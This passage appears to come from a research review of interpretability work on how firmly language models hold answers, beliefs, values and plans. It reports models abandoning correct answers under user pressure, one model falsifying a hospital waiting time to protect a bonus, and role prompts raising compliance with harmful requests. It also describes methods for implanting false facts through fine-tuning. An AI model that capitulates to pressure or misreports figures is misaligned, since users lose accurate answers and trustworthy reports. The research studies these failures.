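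Larger models seem to handle objections better. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged eight models on trivia questions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the ratio of $k$ to $c$ fell from 5.0 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.7 at 14 billion. They describe objections as roughly neutral for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, where the ratio is about 1. By Lee's rule, a ratio of 1 is neutral only if about half the answers are right at first. Qwen2.5-7B got about 60 per cent of the trivia questions right, so at its measured rates a challenge would still lower its accuracy by about 3 points. The correction rates are also unreliable, because the study kept only questions that a simple text match had marked as right, and its "wrong" answers are the few that a stricter grader then rejected.

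### The lead and the push

An obvious guess is that a model keeps the answers it prefers by a wide margin. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, make this precise for objections that name another option. If $\hat a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ is the option the user names, the model's initial lead is

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x)$$

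They compute the same difference again after the user's claim, and the push is the amount by which the lead has shrunk. The user's option can become the model's answer only if

$$\text{push} \ge \text{gap}_0$$

Suppose the model's answer leads the user's option by 3, or odds of about 20 to 1. A push of 2 toward the user's option would leave the model's answer ahead by 1. A push of 4 would put the user's option ahead by 1, though a third option could still overtake both.

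Yao and colleagues call the answer's initial lead "firmness". This report calls it a margin, because it is measured before any pressure is applied. Experiments have to show how well it predicts whether the model will hold its answer under pressure. If wider margins came with correspondingly larger pushes away from the answer, the margin would not predict this.

When the claim comes before the question ("I think the answer is B"), the lead predicts well whether the model will change its answer. Yao and colleagues tested 13 models, including base models, which have only learned to continue text, and assistants trained from them. They sorted each model's right answers into fifths by lead. The lead grew several-fold from the lowest fifth to the highest, but the claim's push varied by a factor of two or three at most, so changed answers were concentrated where leads were narrow. Training a base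 model into an assistant multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, so the assistants changed fewer answers even though the claim's push was just as strong.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from tests of 56 models and 13 kinds of pressure. They also find that the effect depends on the source of the claim, so a statement about firmness has to specify the kind of pressure. A false answer attributed to an expert overturned 55 per cent of right answers, compared with 21 per cent for one attributed to the majority and fewer than 1 per cent for prompts that added social context without endorsing an answer.

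The margin is a much poorer guide to whether a model will keep its answer once the model has stated it and the user disagrees. In the study by Yao and colleagues, "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52 per cent of the assistants' right answers when it came before the question, and 61 to 100 per cent when it came as a reply. Every OLMo-2 assistant changed all of its answers with the widest margins. Qwen2.5 was the exception, changing nearly all of its answers with narrow margins but only about a quarter of those with the widest.

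A bare objection that names no alternative has an intermediate effect. The fully trained assistants abandoned more than half of their answers with a narrow lead and 6 to 52 per cent of those with the widest lead, while base models mostly kept theirs. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 never changed an answer, although it too had to reply with a single letter and faced an almost identical objection. Other details of the prompt may therefore matter a great deal.

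### Certain answers that still change

Most individual changes happen near a model's boundary, where it could easily have answered differently, but most of the total change doesn't necessarily come from there. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled conversations with eleven closed commercial models. They paired each conversation with a matching one that left out the user's objection, so changes that would have happened anyway cancel out. Most of the results concern short moral scenarios, which the model judges wrong or acceptable. Since the activations and most probabilities of closed models are unavailable, they asked each question 21 times and measured certainty by how much the answers agreed.

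A fairly confident opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on questions near the boundary (where at least 4 of the 21 answers dissented) than on questions where all 21 agreed. But the unanimous questions still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions, because there were so many of them. For example, if 200 of 240 questions are unanimous, and an objection changes 15 per cent of those answers and 75 per cent of the other 40, each group contributes 30 changed answers.

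Some of the unanimous answers may be less certain than they look. A model that gives the other answer 13 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of giving the same answer 21 times in a row. But Lee, who reads probabilities directly, also finds that Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 0.9.

Models that resist one kind of objection don't necessarily resist another. Across ten of the models Huang and Zhang tested, how models ranked in susceptibility to a stated opinion was unrelated to how they ranked in susceptibility to a bare challenge, with an average correlation of −0.01. Opinions raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38 points, while a mild challenge raised it by 5. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose by 13 points with opinions and 22 with a mild challenge.

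Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check the answers and see whether the model showed new calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when challenged, and it was far more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without visible calculation and, when the user stated an opinion, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting changed answers alone would suggest that both models hold their answers weakly, even though Sonnet's changes were mostly corrections.

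### Predicting which answers will give way

Since some high-probability answers still give way, Lee tested whether activations contain information about firmness that the margin lacks. A logistic probe read the last token before the model's first answer, when there had been no challenge yet, and predicted which right answers the model would later abandon. The probe alone never did significantly better than first-turn confidence, the probability of the chosen option. Combining the two helped in three of four runs:

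| Model | Longest reply (tokens) | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, confidence and probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 0.747 | 0.804 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 0.797 | 0.841 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 0.754 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 0.777 | no gain |

The run without a gain had only 58 abandoned answers and may have been too small to show one. The gains of 0.04 to 0.06 in the other runs are modest, but they are direct evidence that something readable before the challenge helps to predict firmness. Lee didn't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the question, so the probe may have learned on which subjects the model tends to abandon its answers.

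Lee also tested whether one general tendency to change answers explains both abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. Lee trained a second probe to distinguish wrong answers that the model kept from those it corrected, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. Adding the probe to confidence raised AUROC by up to 0.08 with short replies, but not at all with full replies. The activations were the same in both cases, because the probe read them before the reply began. The tendency it detects apparently determines the outcome only when the reply is too short for the model to reason.

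Steering towards keeping answers had a similar limitation. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, strong steering reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1 per cent to zero. But it also cut corrections of wrong answers from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, so the model kept its answers more often without becoming more accurate.

A probe that reads activations after the objection can also use the model's reaction to it. Aamir and Bin Adil put each question to their models with four styles of objection, including plain doubt and emotional appeals. They computed a direction in activation space from questions on which the model gave way to some objections but resisted others. Comparing outcomes within a question removes the effect of difficulty, along with any firmness the answer has across all objections. The direction can therefore predict which objections will succeed against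 a given answer, but it isn't designed to identify the firmest answers.

Such a probe can mislead if it is tested only on the data used to fit it. In their earlier study of two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), its AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.71 on that data but 0.58 and 0.55 on new questions. In the larger study, no model below 7 billion parameters reached 0.70, the minimum they had set for a usable direction. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.71, Qwen2.5-14B 0.72 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.78.

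Part of the 0.78 score may reflect the style of the objection. Qwen2.5-7B changes its answer more often in response to plain doubt than to emotional appeals, so a probe could score above chance by distinguishing the two kinds of objection. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge this problem in their scan of attention heads. In this model, 57 per cent of heads in the first layer separated the outcomes better than the paper's threshold for chance, although that layer has hardly begun to process the text.

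With the direction removed, Qwen2.5-7B changed 13.0 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 17.8 per cent. Removal had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that better probes find directions with more influence on behaviour, but they base this on only three models. As a control, they removed a poorly performing direction from a smaller model. Removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a better test.

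Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, report a probe accuracy of 99.6 per cent in Gemma-3 4B. However, their examples are whole dialogues, including the model's second reply. If the probe reads activations after that reply has started, it could infer the outcome from an apology in the text. Their steering results are more convincing. Steering selected attention heads raised Gemma's accuracy after a challenge from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent, while steering in random directions left it at 42.7 per cent. The accuracy of its first answers hardly changed.

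A model's answers without pressure are poor predictors of which answers it will abandon when challenged, and so are related models' answers under pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 families of training runs through 741 saved versions. It measured how much each version helped predict which moral verdicts the finished model would abandon under an opposing opinion, beyond what that version's answers without pressure could predict. For six finished models, predictions from the model's own last main training stage removed 85 to 98 per cent of the remaining error. Predictions from a related model trained from the same base removed at most 44 per cent, and those from the base itself at most 15. Adding activations recorded under pressure improved predictions from related models and bases by up to 26 points. A probe for firmness may therefore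 need retraining after each major training stage.

### Stated opinions and bare doubt use different components

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model through which a user's opinion changes its answer. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same question with and without a false opinion from the user, then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If copying one attention head's output restores the right answer, that head helped cause the model's change of answer.

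The user's opinion begins to affect the last token's activations around layer 12, but the model doesn't start retrieving an answer until layer 17. A small set of early heads carries the opinion. Probes on these heads could detect the answer the user had suggested but not the correct one. Switching a few of the heads off removed most of the agreement with false opinions while reducing ordinary accuracy only slightly. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user stated the opinion after the model had answered, or described an option without naming it.

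A bare "Are you sure?" works through partly different heads. Only four of the top ten were the same, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings was 0.27. Several of the heads specific to bare doubt contained the model's original right answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Since commercial models' rankings in the two settings were also unrelated, there is good evidence that resistance to opinions and resistance to doubt are partly separate. The study doesn't provide a measure of firmness, though, because it analysed only questions on which the model had given way.

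### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and test whether its activations indicate how well the belief will hold up when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. One method stated the fact in a persuasive system prompt. Another, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on tens of thousands of generated documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers then told the model to distrust what it had been taught, asked it to find errors in text based on the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

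Standard truth probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the implanted facts as true, whether the facts came from the prompt or from training. Under pressure, models often abandoned the prompted facts but kept most of the trained-in ones, so the probes matched behaviour only for the trained-in facts. This may be because the probes detect what is true according to the context, much as a label-free probe found the opinion of a character called Alice.

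Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter model. The probes detected most of the implanted facts, including many from fine-tuning. They missed only the most plausible ones, mainly invented events from after the model's training data ended. The model may still believe the facts that the probes detected, because a probe could be picking up quirks of style in the generated documents. The trained-in facts that contradicted basic science were also fragile. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but rejected it when asked to check a text for errors.

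Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also found a mismatch between a model's activations and how well its beliefs survive challenge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by the fact in a special tag, so that the model would believe any new fact placed there. To look for hidden disbelief, they translated its middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". When the tag held a false fact, these terms were common in the original model's translations, but about as rare in the trained model's as for true facts. Yet the trained model abandoned its new beliefs under repeated objections more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact. The translation was fitted to the original model, so it may have missed disbelief that the trained model represents differently. But a belief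 can also be fragile without the model representing it as false, for instance if the model defers to the user.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compare the two kinds of measure directly. They trained Llama 3.3 70B in several ways to adopt false beliefs, such as those of historical figures. They measured how far each method moved the false statements on a truth probe's scale, where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Then they had the model assert a false claim and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

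| Training | Shift on the truth scale | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a historical figure's answers | +0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training in the figure's character | +0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful training that causes broad misbehaviour | +0.28 | 56% |

The smallest shift goes with the weakest defence, but a shift more than twice as large as the one from character training did not increase firmness further. The two figures in the last row also cover different sets of statements, since the shift is for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the share defended is for thirteen kinds of claim.

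## Strength of values and preferences

A model can also hold preferences and moral principles more or less firmly. Researchers use the word "value" for several things. In reinforcement learning, where models learn from rewards, it means an estimate of how well the current attempt is going. Elsewhere it can mean a preference between options or a principle the model acts on, such as honesty.

Suppose a model has to report a hospital's average waiting time, and the staff will lose a bonus unless it reports a figure below the true one. The model may estimate that its report is going well, prefer writing it to some other task, and have a principle against reporting false figures. The estimate, the preference and the principle can each be strong while the other two are weak.

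### Confidence in the current attempt

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for the estimate of progress in Qwen3-8B. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies +1 or −1 to each attempt. The player eventually discovers the rule, so in the next paragraph it can expect a +1 once the dash is in place. The researchers ran these conversations through Qwen, averaged its activations on the words after the dash and subtracted the average on the words before it. The value axis is the mean of these differences over all conversations. A text's value reading is the average cosine between Qwen's activations on the text and this axis.

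The axis separates words before the key word from words after it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 new rules. Words late in a paragraph may differ from early ones in other ways, so results on other tasks are more informative. The researchers asked the model whether its answers to competition mathematics problems were correct, and the axis reading just before its reply separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUROC above 0.75. The reading also drops just before the model writes a phrase such as "Wait", and steering towards high value makes such phrases rarer.

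The axis therefore seems to measure confidence in the current attempt rather than correctness alone. Replacing the variable names in a working program with single letters lowers the reading more clearly than adding a real bug does.

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of the model, each to prefer one word. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. In the test, each version picked from a short list such as "dolphin", "broccoli", "bolt cutter" and "accordion".

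| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks the preferred word | 27% | 88% |
| The preferred word has the highest value reading in the model's reply | 21% | 36.2% |
| The preferred word has the highest value reading in the user's list (ten versions only) | 19.3% | 20.2% |

Training produced a strong preference but only a modest change in the readings. Identifying the preferred word from the axis gives the wrong answer in nearly two-thirds of trials, although the model picks that word almost nine times out of ten. The training also affected the model's confidence more widely. When the researchers told some of the trained versions to use their preferred word in variable names, those versions wrote code with fewer comments, as the original model does when steered towards high value.

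When the model chose from the user's list, the readings hardly changed. Steering a listed word along the value axis didn't make the original model pick it more often. Steering along another direction, which contrasts the paragraph that first earns a +1 with the next one, raised the rate at which the model picked the word from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is already writing, not how desirable an option is. The axis is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the model prefers something.

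### How strongly a model prefers one task to another

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave a model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. They used the choices to fit a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks. Two tasks get scores that are far apart if the model consistently chooses one over the other. A linear probe then predicted a task's score from the activations at the end of its prompt.

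On new tasks, the predictions correlate with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers leave a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic are still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a separate model's embeddings of the same tasks does worse. Since the scores are graded and based on the model's own choices, these results are good evidence that activations contain information about the strength of a preference.

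A strong preference can still be easy to reverse with a prompt. The researchers compared the main probe's scores for responses that fulfil harmful requests and matched harmless ones. Under the default prompt, the harmless responses scored 4.52 higher on average in Gemma. When the prompt told the model to play an evil character, the harmful ones scored 1.15 higher. A probe on text embeddings still scored the harmless responses higher, so the changed wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The main probe's scores follow the preference as it changes.

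Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices by pushing the activations on one task's tokens up and the other's down. Gemma's rate of choosing the first task varied from about 1 to 99 per cent, depending on which task's activations were pushed up, while random directions had no effect. They found no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted preferences better there.

### Preferences created by a hidden state

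Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, created preferences instead of reading existing ones. Valence is how good or bad a state is. To make their steering vector, they subtracted the mean activation on passages about states such as distress and dread from the mean activation on passages about states such as contentment and relief, and removed the main directions of variation in neutral text.

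Researchers give the model two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and have it write about its experience in each zone six times. They steer it only during the turns about one zone. They then turn off the steering and ask which zone it would like to continue in. Positive steering makes the model more likely to choose the steered zone, but it also makes the passages about that zone more cheerful, and those passages are still in the model's context when it chooses.

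A second design rules out this explanation. The model writes all the passages without steering, and the researchers then run the text through it again, steering only on the passages about one zone. As the model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, which its attention layers use later. The text is the same in every condition, and only the cache differs. Berg and Kaiser measure the effect as Δm, the change in the steered zone's margin over the other zone. If the model is evenly split with the unsteered cache and gives the steered zone a probability of 0.73 with the steered cache, Δm is about 1.

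In OLMo-2-32B, Δm rose steadily with the strength and sign of the steering, while random directions had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models tested, but in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B it depended on the wording of the question or the strength of the steering. In the five models with a clear result, vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as large against small, had smaller effects than valence. The hidden state could even outweigh the text, since negative steering applied while the researchers rebuilt the cache could reverse the preference for a zone whose passages were more positive.

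The experiment measures a preference between options and shows that a stronger internal state can lead to a stronger preference later. It doesn't show that anyone could read the strength of a preference the model already had. The state also seems to become a property of the zone rather than the model's own attitude. When the same passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering changed the model's choice by about as much, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. Steering also changed the model's predictions about someone who had never been to either zone.

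In tests on saved versions of OLMo-2-32B, most of the effect appeared during DPO. Berg and Kaiser also gave the finished model a tool for clearing an unexplained "adjustment". The model used it on about 35 per cent of turns under full negative steering and 21 per cent at half strength. The rate was about 7 per cent for random directions and 4 to 5 per cent for positive steering. This looks like graded avoidance, although negative steering may also make the model write as if something needs fixing.

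### Value probes mostly detect topics

Probes for human values are usually trained on labels that describe a text's content rather than how firmly the model holds the value. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including equality, courage and patriotism. GPT-4o rated every word in the training texts from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value, and the probes learned to predict these ratings. In one passage, "patriotism" gets 6 and "nation" gets 4. An attack on patriotism would presumably get a high reading too.

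Steering along these directions changes the model's decisions, mainly when it has no strong leaning. That could mean that strongly held values are harder to steer, but any probability near 0 or 1 is hard to change with a fixed amount of steering.

Other probes have similar limits. Those in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones, so they also detect content. Those in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) predict a ten-part profile of how people classify moral situations, and the best probe explains only 26 per cent of the profile's variation. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to predict how people with given characteristics vote, so the preferences are not the model's own.

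A value a model holds may not have a single strength for a probe to find. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred models' values separately from short and long answers to everyday dilemmas, and found only a weak correlation between the two sets of values.

### Directions for character traits

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. As *PERSONA* (2026) describes the method, a language model turns a description of the trait into five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and another model rates each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for responses that show the trait and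 for those that suppress it. Half of the questions are used to build the vector and the other half to test it.

Responses are rated on a scale, but the vector may not reflect how high each one scored. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) builds a vector for altruism from pairs of responses, and uses a pair if the altruistic response scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. Responses rated 55 and 95 therefore have equal weight.

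Chen, Arditi and colleagues used their vectors to predict and steer behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) also credit them with showing that later training can shift a model's character along such directions, often in unexpected ways. The vectors predict how strongly a model expresses a trait, but a model can express a trait strongly even if it would drop it after one objection.

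Two follow-ups are more directly relevant to strength. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the vectors form within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3's pretraining, and that these early vectors can steer the finished assistant. Finding a direction for a trait is therefore not evidence that the finished model holds the trait firmly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the method to 53 traits and classifies how each one responds as steering gets stronger. This is closer to measuring firmness, but a trait's resistance to steering may differ from its resistance to an argument or an incentive.

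### Do activations predict that a value will give way?

Models do act against principles they endorse. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) had models judge cases like the hospital one and, in separate calls, act in them. In the original case, the average wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus for reporting a figure below 30 would fund three jobs, including that of the character the model plays. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that reporting the honest figure was right, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

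The model acted against its judgement about one time in five in scenarios chosen because its actions leaned towards the violation, more often than in matched scenarios without the pressure. Across all scenarios, pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by only 1.8 percentage points. The gap was 2.8 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and indistinguishable from zero in Tulu 3, which a different developer trained from the same base model. How well a principle holds up therefore depends on later training. These measurements come from choices and output probabilities, not activations.

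Models also change their moral answers under pressure from users. Across nine models in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), pressure towards the benchmark's answer succeeded in 36.8 per cent of moral cases and pressure away from it in 37.1 per cent. On factual questions the rates were 40.2 and 31.8 per cent, so the direction of the pressure made at least some difference.

A model's written reasoning gives some indication of how easily persuasion will change its moral judgement. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had another model label each step of a moral argument by its ethical framework, such as duties or consequences. Attempts at persuasion changed the judgement in 88.3 per cent of cases if the reasoning had switched frameworks and 68.3 per cent if it hadn't. The comparison covers only 40 reasoning traces, with three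 attempts on each. It relies on the labels of the text, although the researchers also trained probes to read the frameworks from activations.

Huang and Cai used activations to help predict when a model would abandon a moral verdict. They took those activations from related models already under pressure, not from the finished model before the pressure began. They had also inserted the verdicts into the conversation, so the verdicts were not necessarily the model's own.

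*The Assistant Axis* comes closest to an early reading of firmness. Its axis is the difference between the mean activations for the model's default character and those for many other roles, from analyst to ghost. Lu and colleagues had models play a role and answer an unrelated question, then made harmful requests. Models complied more often when their first response was further from the default character, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But roles at similar distances, such as angel and demon, lead to different rates of harm, and the role is already clear from the prompt. The position on the axis also depends mostly on the user's latest message, so it describes the model's current state better than any lasting firmness. The researchers use it to predict that a model will behave out of character, not that it will give up a value it has stated.

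No study appears to have predicted, from activations recorded before any pressure, that a model's stated value will give way. Studies of activations have covered preferences and the expression of traits, but not firmness. A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap. Researchers could record activations while a model judges the hospital case and many others like it, then test whether a probe predicts where the model will later act against its judgement. The probe would have to predict this better than both the probability of the judgement and a classifier that reads only the scenario. The experiment would also need a control without pressure, because models sometimes change moral verdicts anyway. An early version of OLMo-3 7B abandoned planted verdicts with a probability of 0.46 after a neutral remark.

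## Planned text and chosen actions

A plan is more specific than a value. It concerns words the model has yet to write or an action it has yet to take. Activations often carry information about these future words and actions, but that information alone doesn't make a plan. If a user asks for a recipe, the request is enough to predict that the answer will contain a list of ingredients, so a probe could predict the list whether or not anything in the model is already preparing it.

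### A strict definition of planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, add a condition: a representation of a later word must also influence the text that leads up to it. They work with features, which are directions in activation space. A small network called a sparse autoencoder finds them by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Let $y_n$ be the token the model is about to write and $y_m$ a token it will write later. A feature active before $y_n$ counts as a plan for $y_m$ if it passes two tests:

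- When the model's final step converts the feature into vocabulary scores, $y_m$ is among the highest-scoring tokens.
- Subtracting the feature from the activations changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

If a feature affects only the later word itself, at the moment the model writes it, the model is improvising.

The best-known example of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line is about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". As Nainani and colleagues retell it, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of that line. Haiku normally ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful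 habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too, as the definition requires.

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completes the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of its features pass both tests. Some of the features behind "habit" respond to the sounds in "grab it", and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to". The features that point to "habit" itself have an effect only at the last word, so the model seems to have found the rhyme when it reached that word.

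The same model does plan in some of the 60 short programming tasks that Nainani and colleagues selected. In one, it has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature pointing to that "1" is active before the model writes a comma that comes eight tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppress this feature, the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma, the "1" never appears, and the program fails its test. Gemma improvises on other tasks, and sometimes on the next token. Before instruction training, the model can solve the improvised cases but does worse on those that involve planning.

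The definition probably misses some plans. A plan for a general approach, such as solving a problem backwards, may not point to any particular word. Nainani and colleagues also leave cases undecided when the later word already occurs in the prompt, because the feature may only reflect the earlier occurrence. This precaution is sensible for poems but makes the test hard to apply to many actions. An agent's prompt usually lists the available tools and moves, so it nearly always contains the word for the chosen action.

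### How much of a response can be predicted

Other researchers use "planning" for anything a probe can predict about later text. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks on activations from the prompt to predict six properties of the whole response:

| Kind of property | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Structure | The length of the response; the number of reasoning steps |
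| Content | The animal chosen for a story; the option chosen after an explanation |
| Behaviour | Whether the answer is right; whether the model's verdict on a statement matches the truth |

The probes did better than chance on all six properties in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including on a second set of prompts for each task. Larger models in the same family were easier to predict. Dong and colleagues call the fifth property "answer confidence", but its labels record only whether the answer was correct.

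The model always picked its most probable token in this study, so the prompt completely determined the response. Everything the probes predicted was therefore implicit in the prompt, and the results show that the activations contain it in a form that is fairly easy to read. A person could also make a decent guess at some properties from the prompt, such as that a request for an essay will get a longer response than a request for a date. By the strict definition, such prediction is at most half of the evidence for a plan.

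Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, explicitly define planning as decodable information and measure how much there is. They took activations from Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from them. Their best reconstructions had a similarity of 0.55 to the real paragraph, where 1 is identical in meaning. A model given only the paragraph's first five tokens reached 0.50, and one given nothing reached 0.20. So the activations at the break were about as useful for reconstruction as the next five tokens. They mostly convey the paragraph's subject and few of its details. In a related test on Gemma-2-9B, reconstructions from the break resembled the next paragraph much more closely (0.48) than those from just before it (0.12).

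Exact words are harder to predict than subjects. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token that a model would write a given number of positions later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token is. This result is a useful negative control because it means that successful prediction over that distance needs a special explanation.

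In couplets, the final rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet a probe at the break predicts it far better than a probe predicts the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text. The probe at the break also outperforms a probe one token later, by a margin that grows with model size from 0.11 to 0.38 in the Gemma-3 family.

How far ahead a model's activations carry information about its later text depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial tasks. They measured the mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) between a compressed summary of the activations before the response and the activations that produce each later token. It fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens when the models continued a sentence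 in an invented grammar, but stayed high when they had to find a path through a network of points. On short paths, it was even higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, perhaps because the model works backwards from the goal.

### Rhymes that are readable but unused

A probe may detect the rhyme at the line break only because the model's attention has copied information there from the end of the first line. To test whether the model uses this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the break with those from a couplet that needed a different rhyme. For example, they inserted activations from a line ending in "fear" into one ending in "fright". If the model relies on the activations at the break, the second line should rhyme with "fear".

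| Model | New rhyme after replacing the break | New rhyme after replacing the first line's last word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

Eleven other, smaller models also changed their rhyme in at most 7 per cent of cases when the researchers replaced the break. In nearly all the models, the information at the break has little effect, and the model gets the rhyme from the rhyming word itself when it has to produce one. The exception is Gemma-3-27B, whose behaviour Ma and Rui traced to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the break. The percentages come from only five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each, but the difference is too large for the small sample to matter much.

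Even Gemma-3-27B may not have planned a specific word. The activations at the line break could contain only the sound the line must end with, and the model could still choose between "night" and "light" when it reaches the end of the line. Ma and Rui count whether the rhyme changes, but the strict definition of planning also requires a particular later word and a change in the words before it. Their result is good evidence that the model stores a constraint on its later text and uses it.

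### Tool calls predicted before any reasoning

An agent's actions are easier to label than its plans for text. One common action is a tool call, in which the model asks an outside program for something such as a web search or a calculation. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied the choice to call a tool in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. The test cases include requests that suit the available tools, requests that don't, and requests that leave out information the tool needs.

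A linear probe on the model's activations before the first reasoning token predicts whether the model will call a tool. Its AUROC is above 0.95 for three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 for the fourth. The AUROC drops about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then recovers, and is close to 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning agree more than 80 per cent of the time.

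The dip could mean that the model reconsiders, or the choice may just be harder to find early in a trace, where the single token each probe reads often belongs to a restatement of the request. Dong and colleagues see a similar dip in the middle of responses and think it shows the model turning to local details. They seem to have applied probes trained on prompts to later positions, which could produce a dip by itself. Esakkiraja and colleagues train a new probe for each position, so this can't explain the dip they found.

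The early readings are impressive, but the model's choice is often predictable from the prompt alone. A competent model will usually call a tool that fits the request and decline one that doesn't, so a probe that detected only this fit would also predict most of the model's choices. The paper doesn't compare the probes with a classifier that reads only the prompt.

In the steering test, the researchers added or subtracted the difference between the mean activations for tool calls and for other responses, using 100 new examples per condition. The table shows how many choices changed at the strongest setting with reasoning turned on.

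| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

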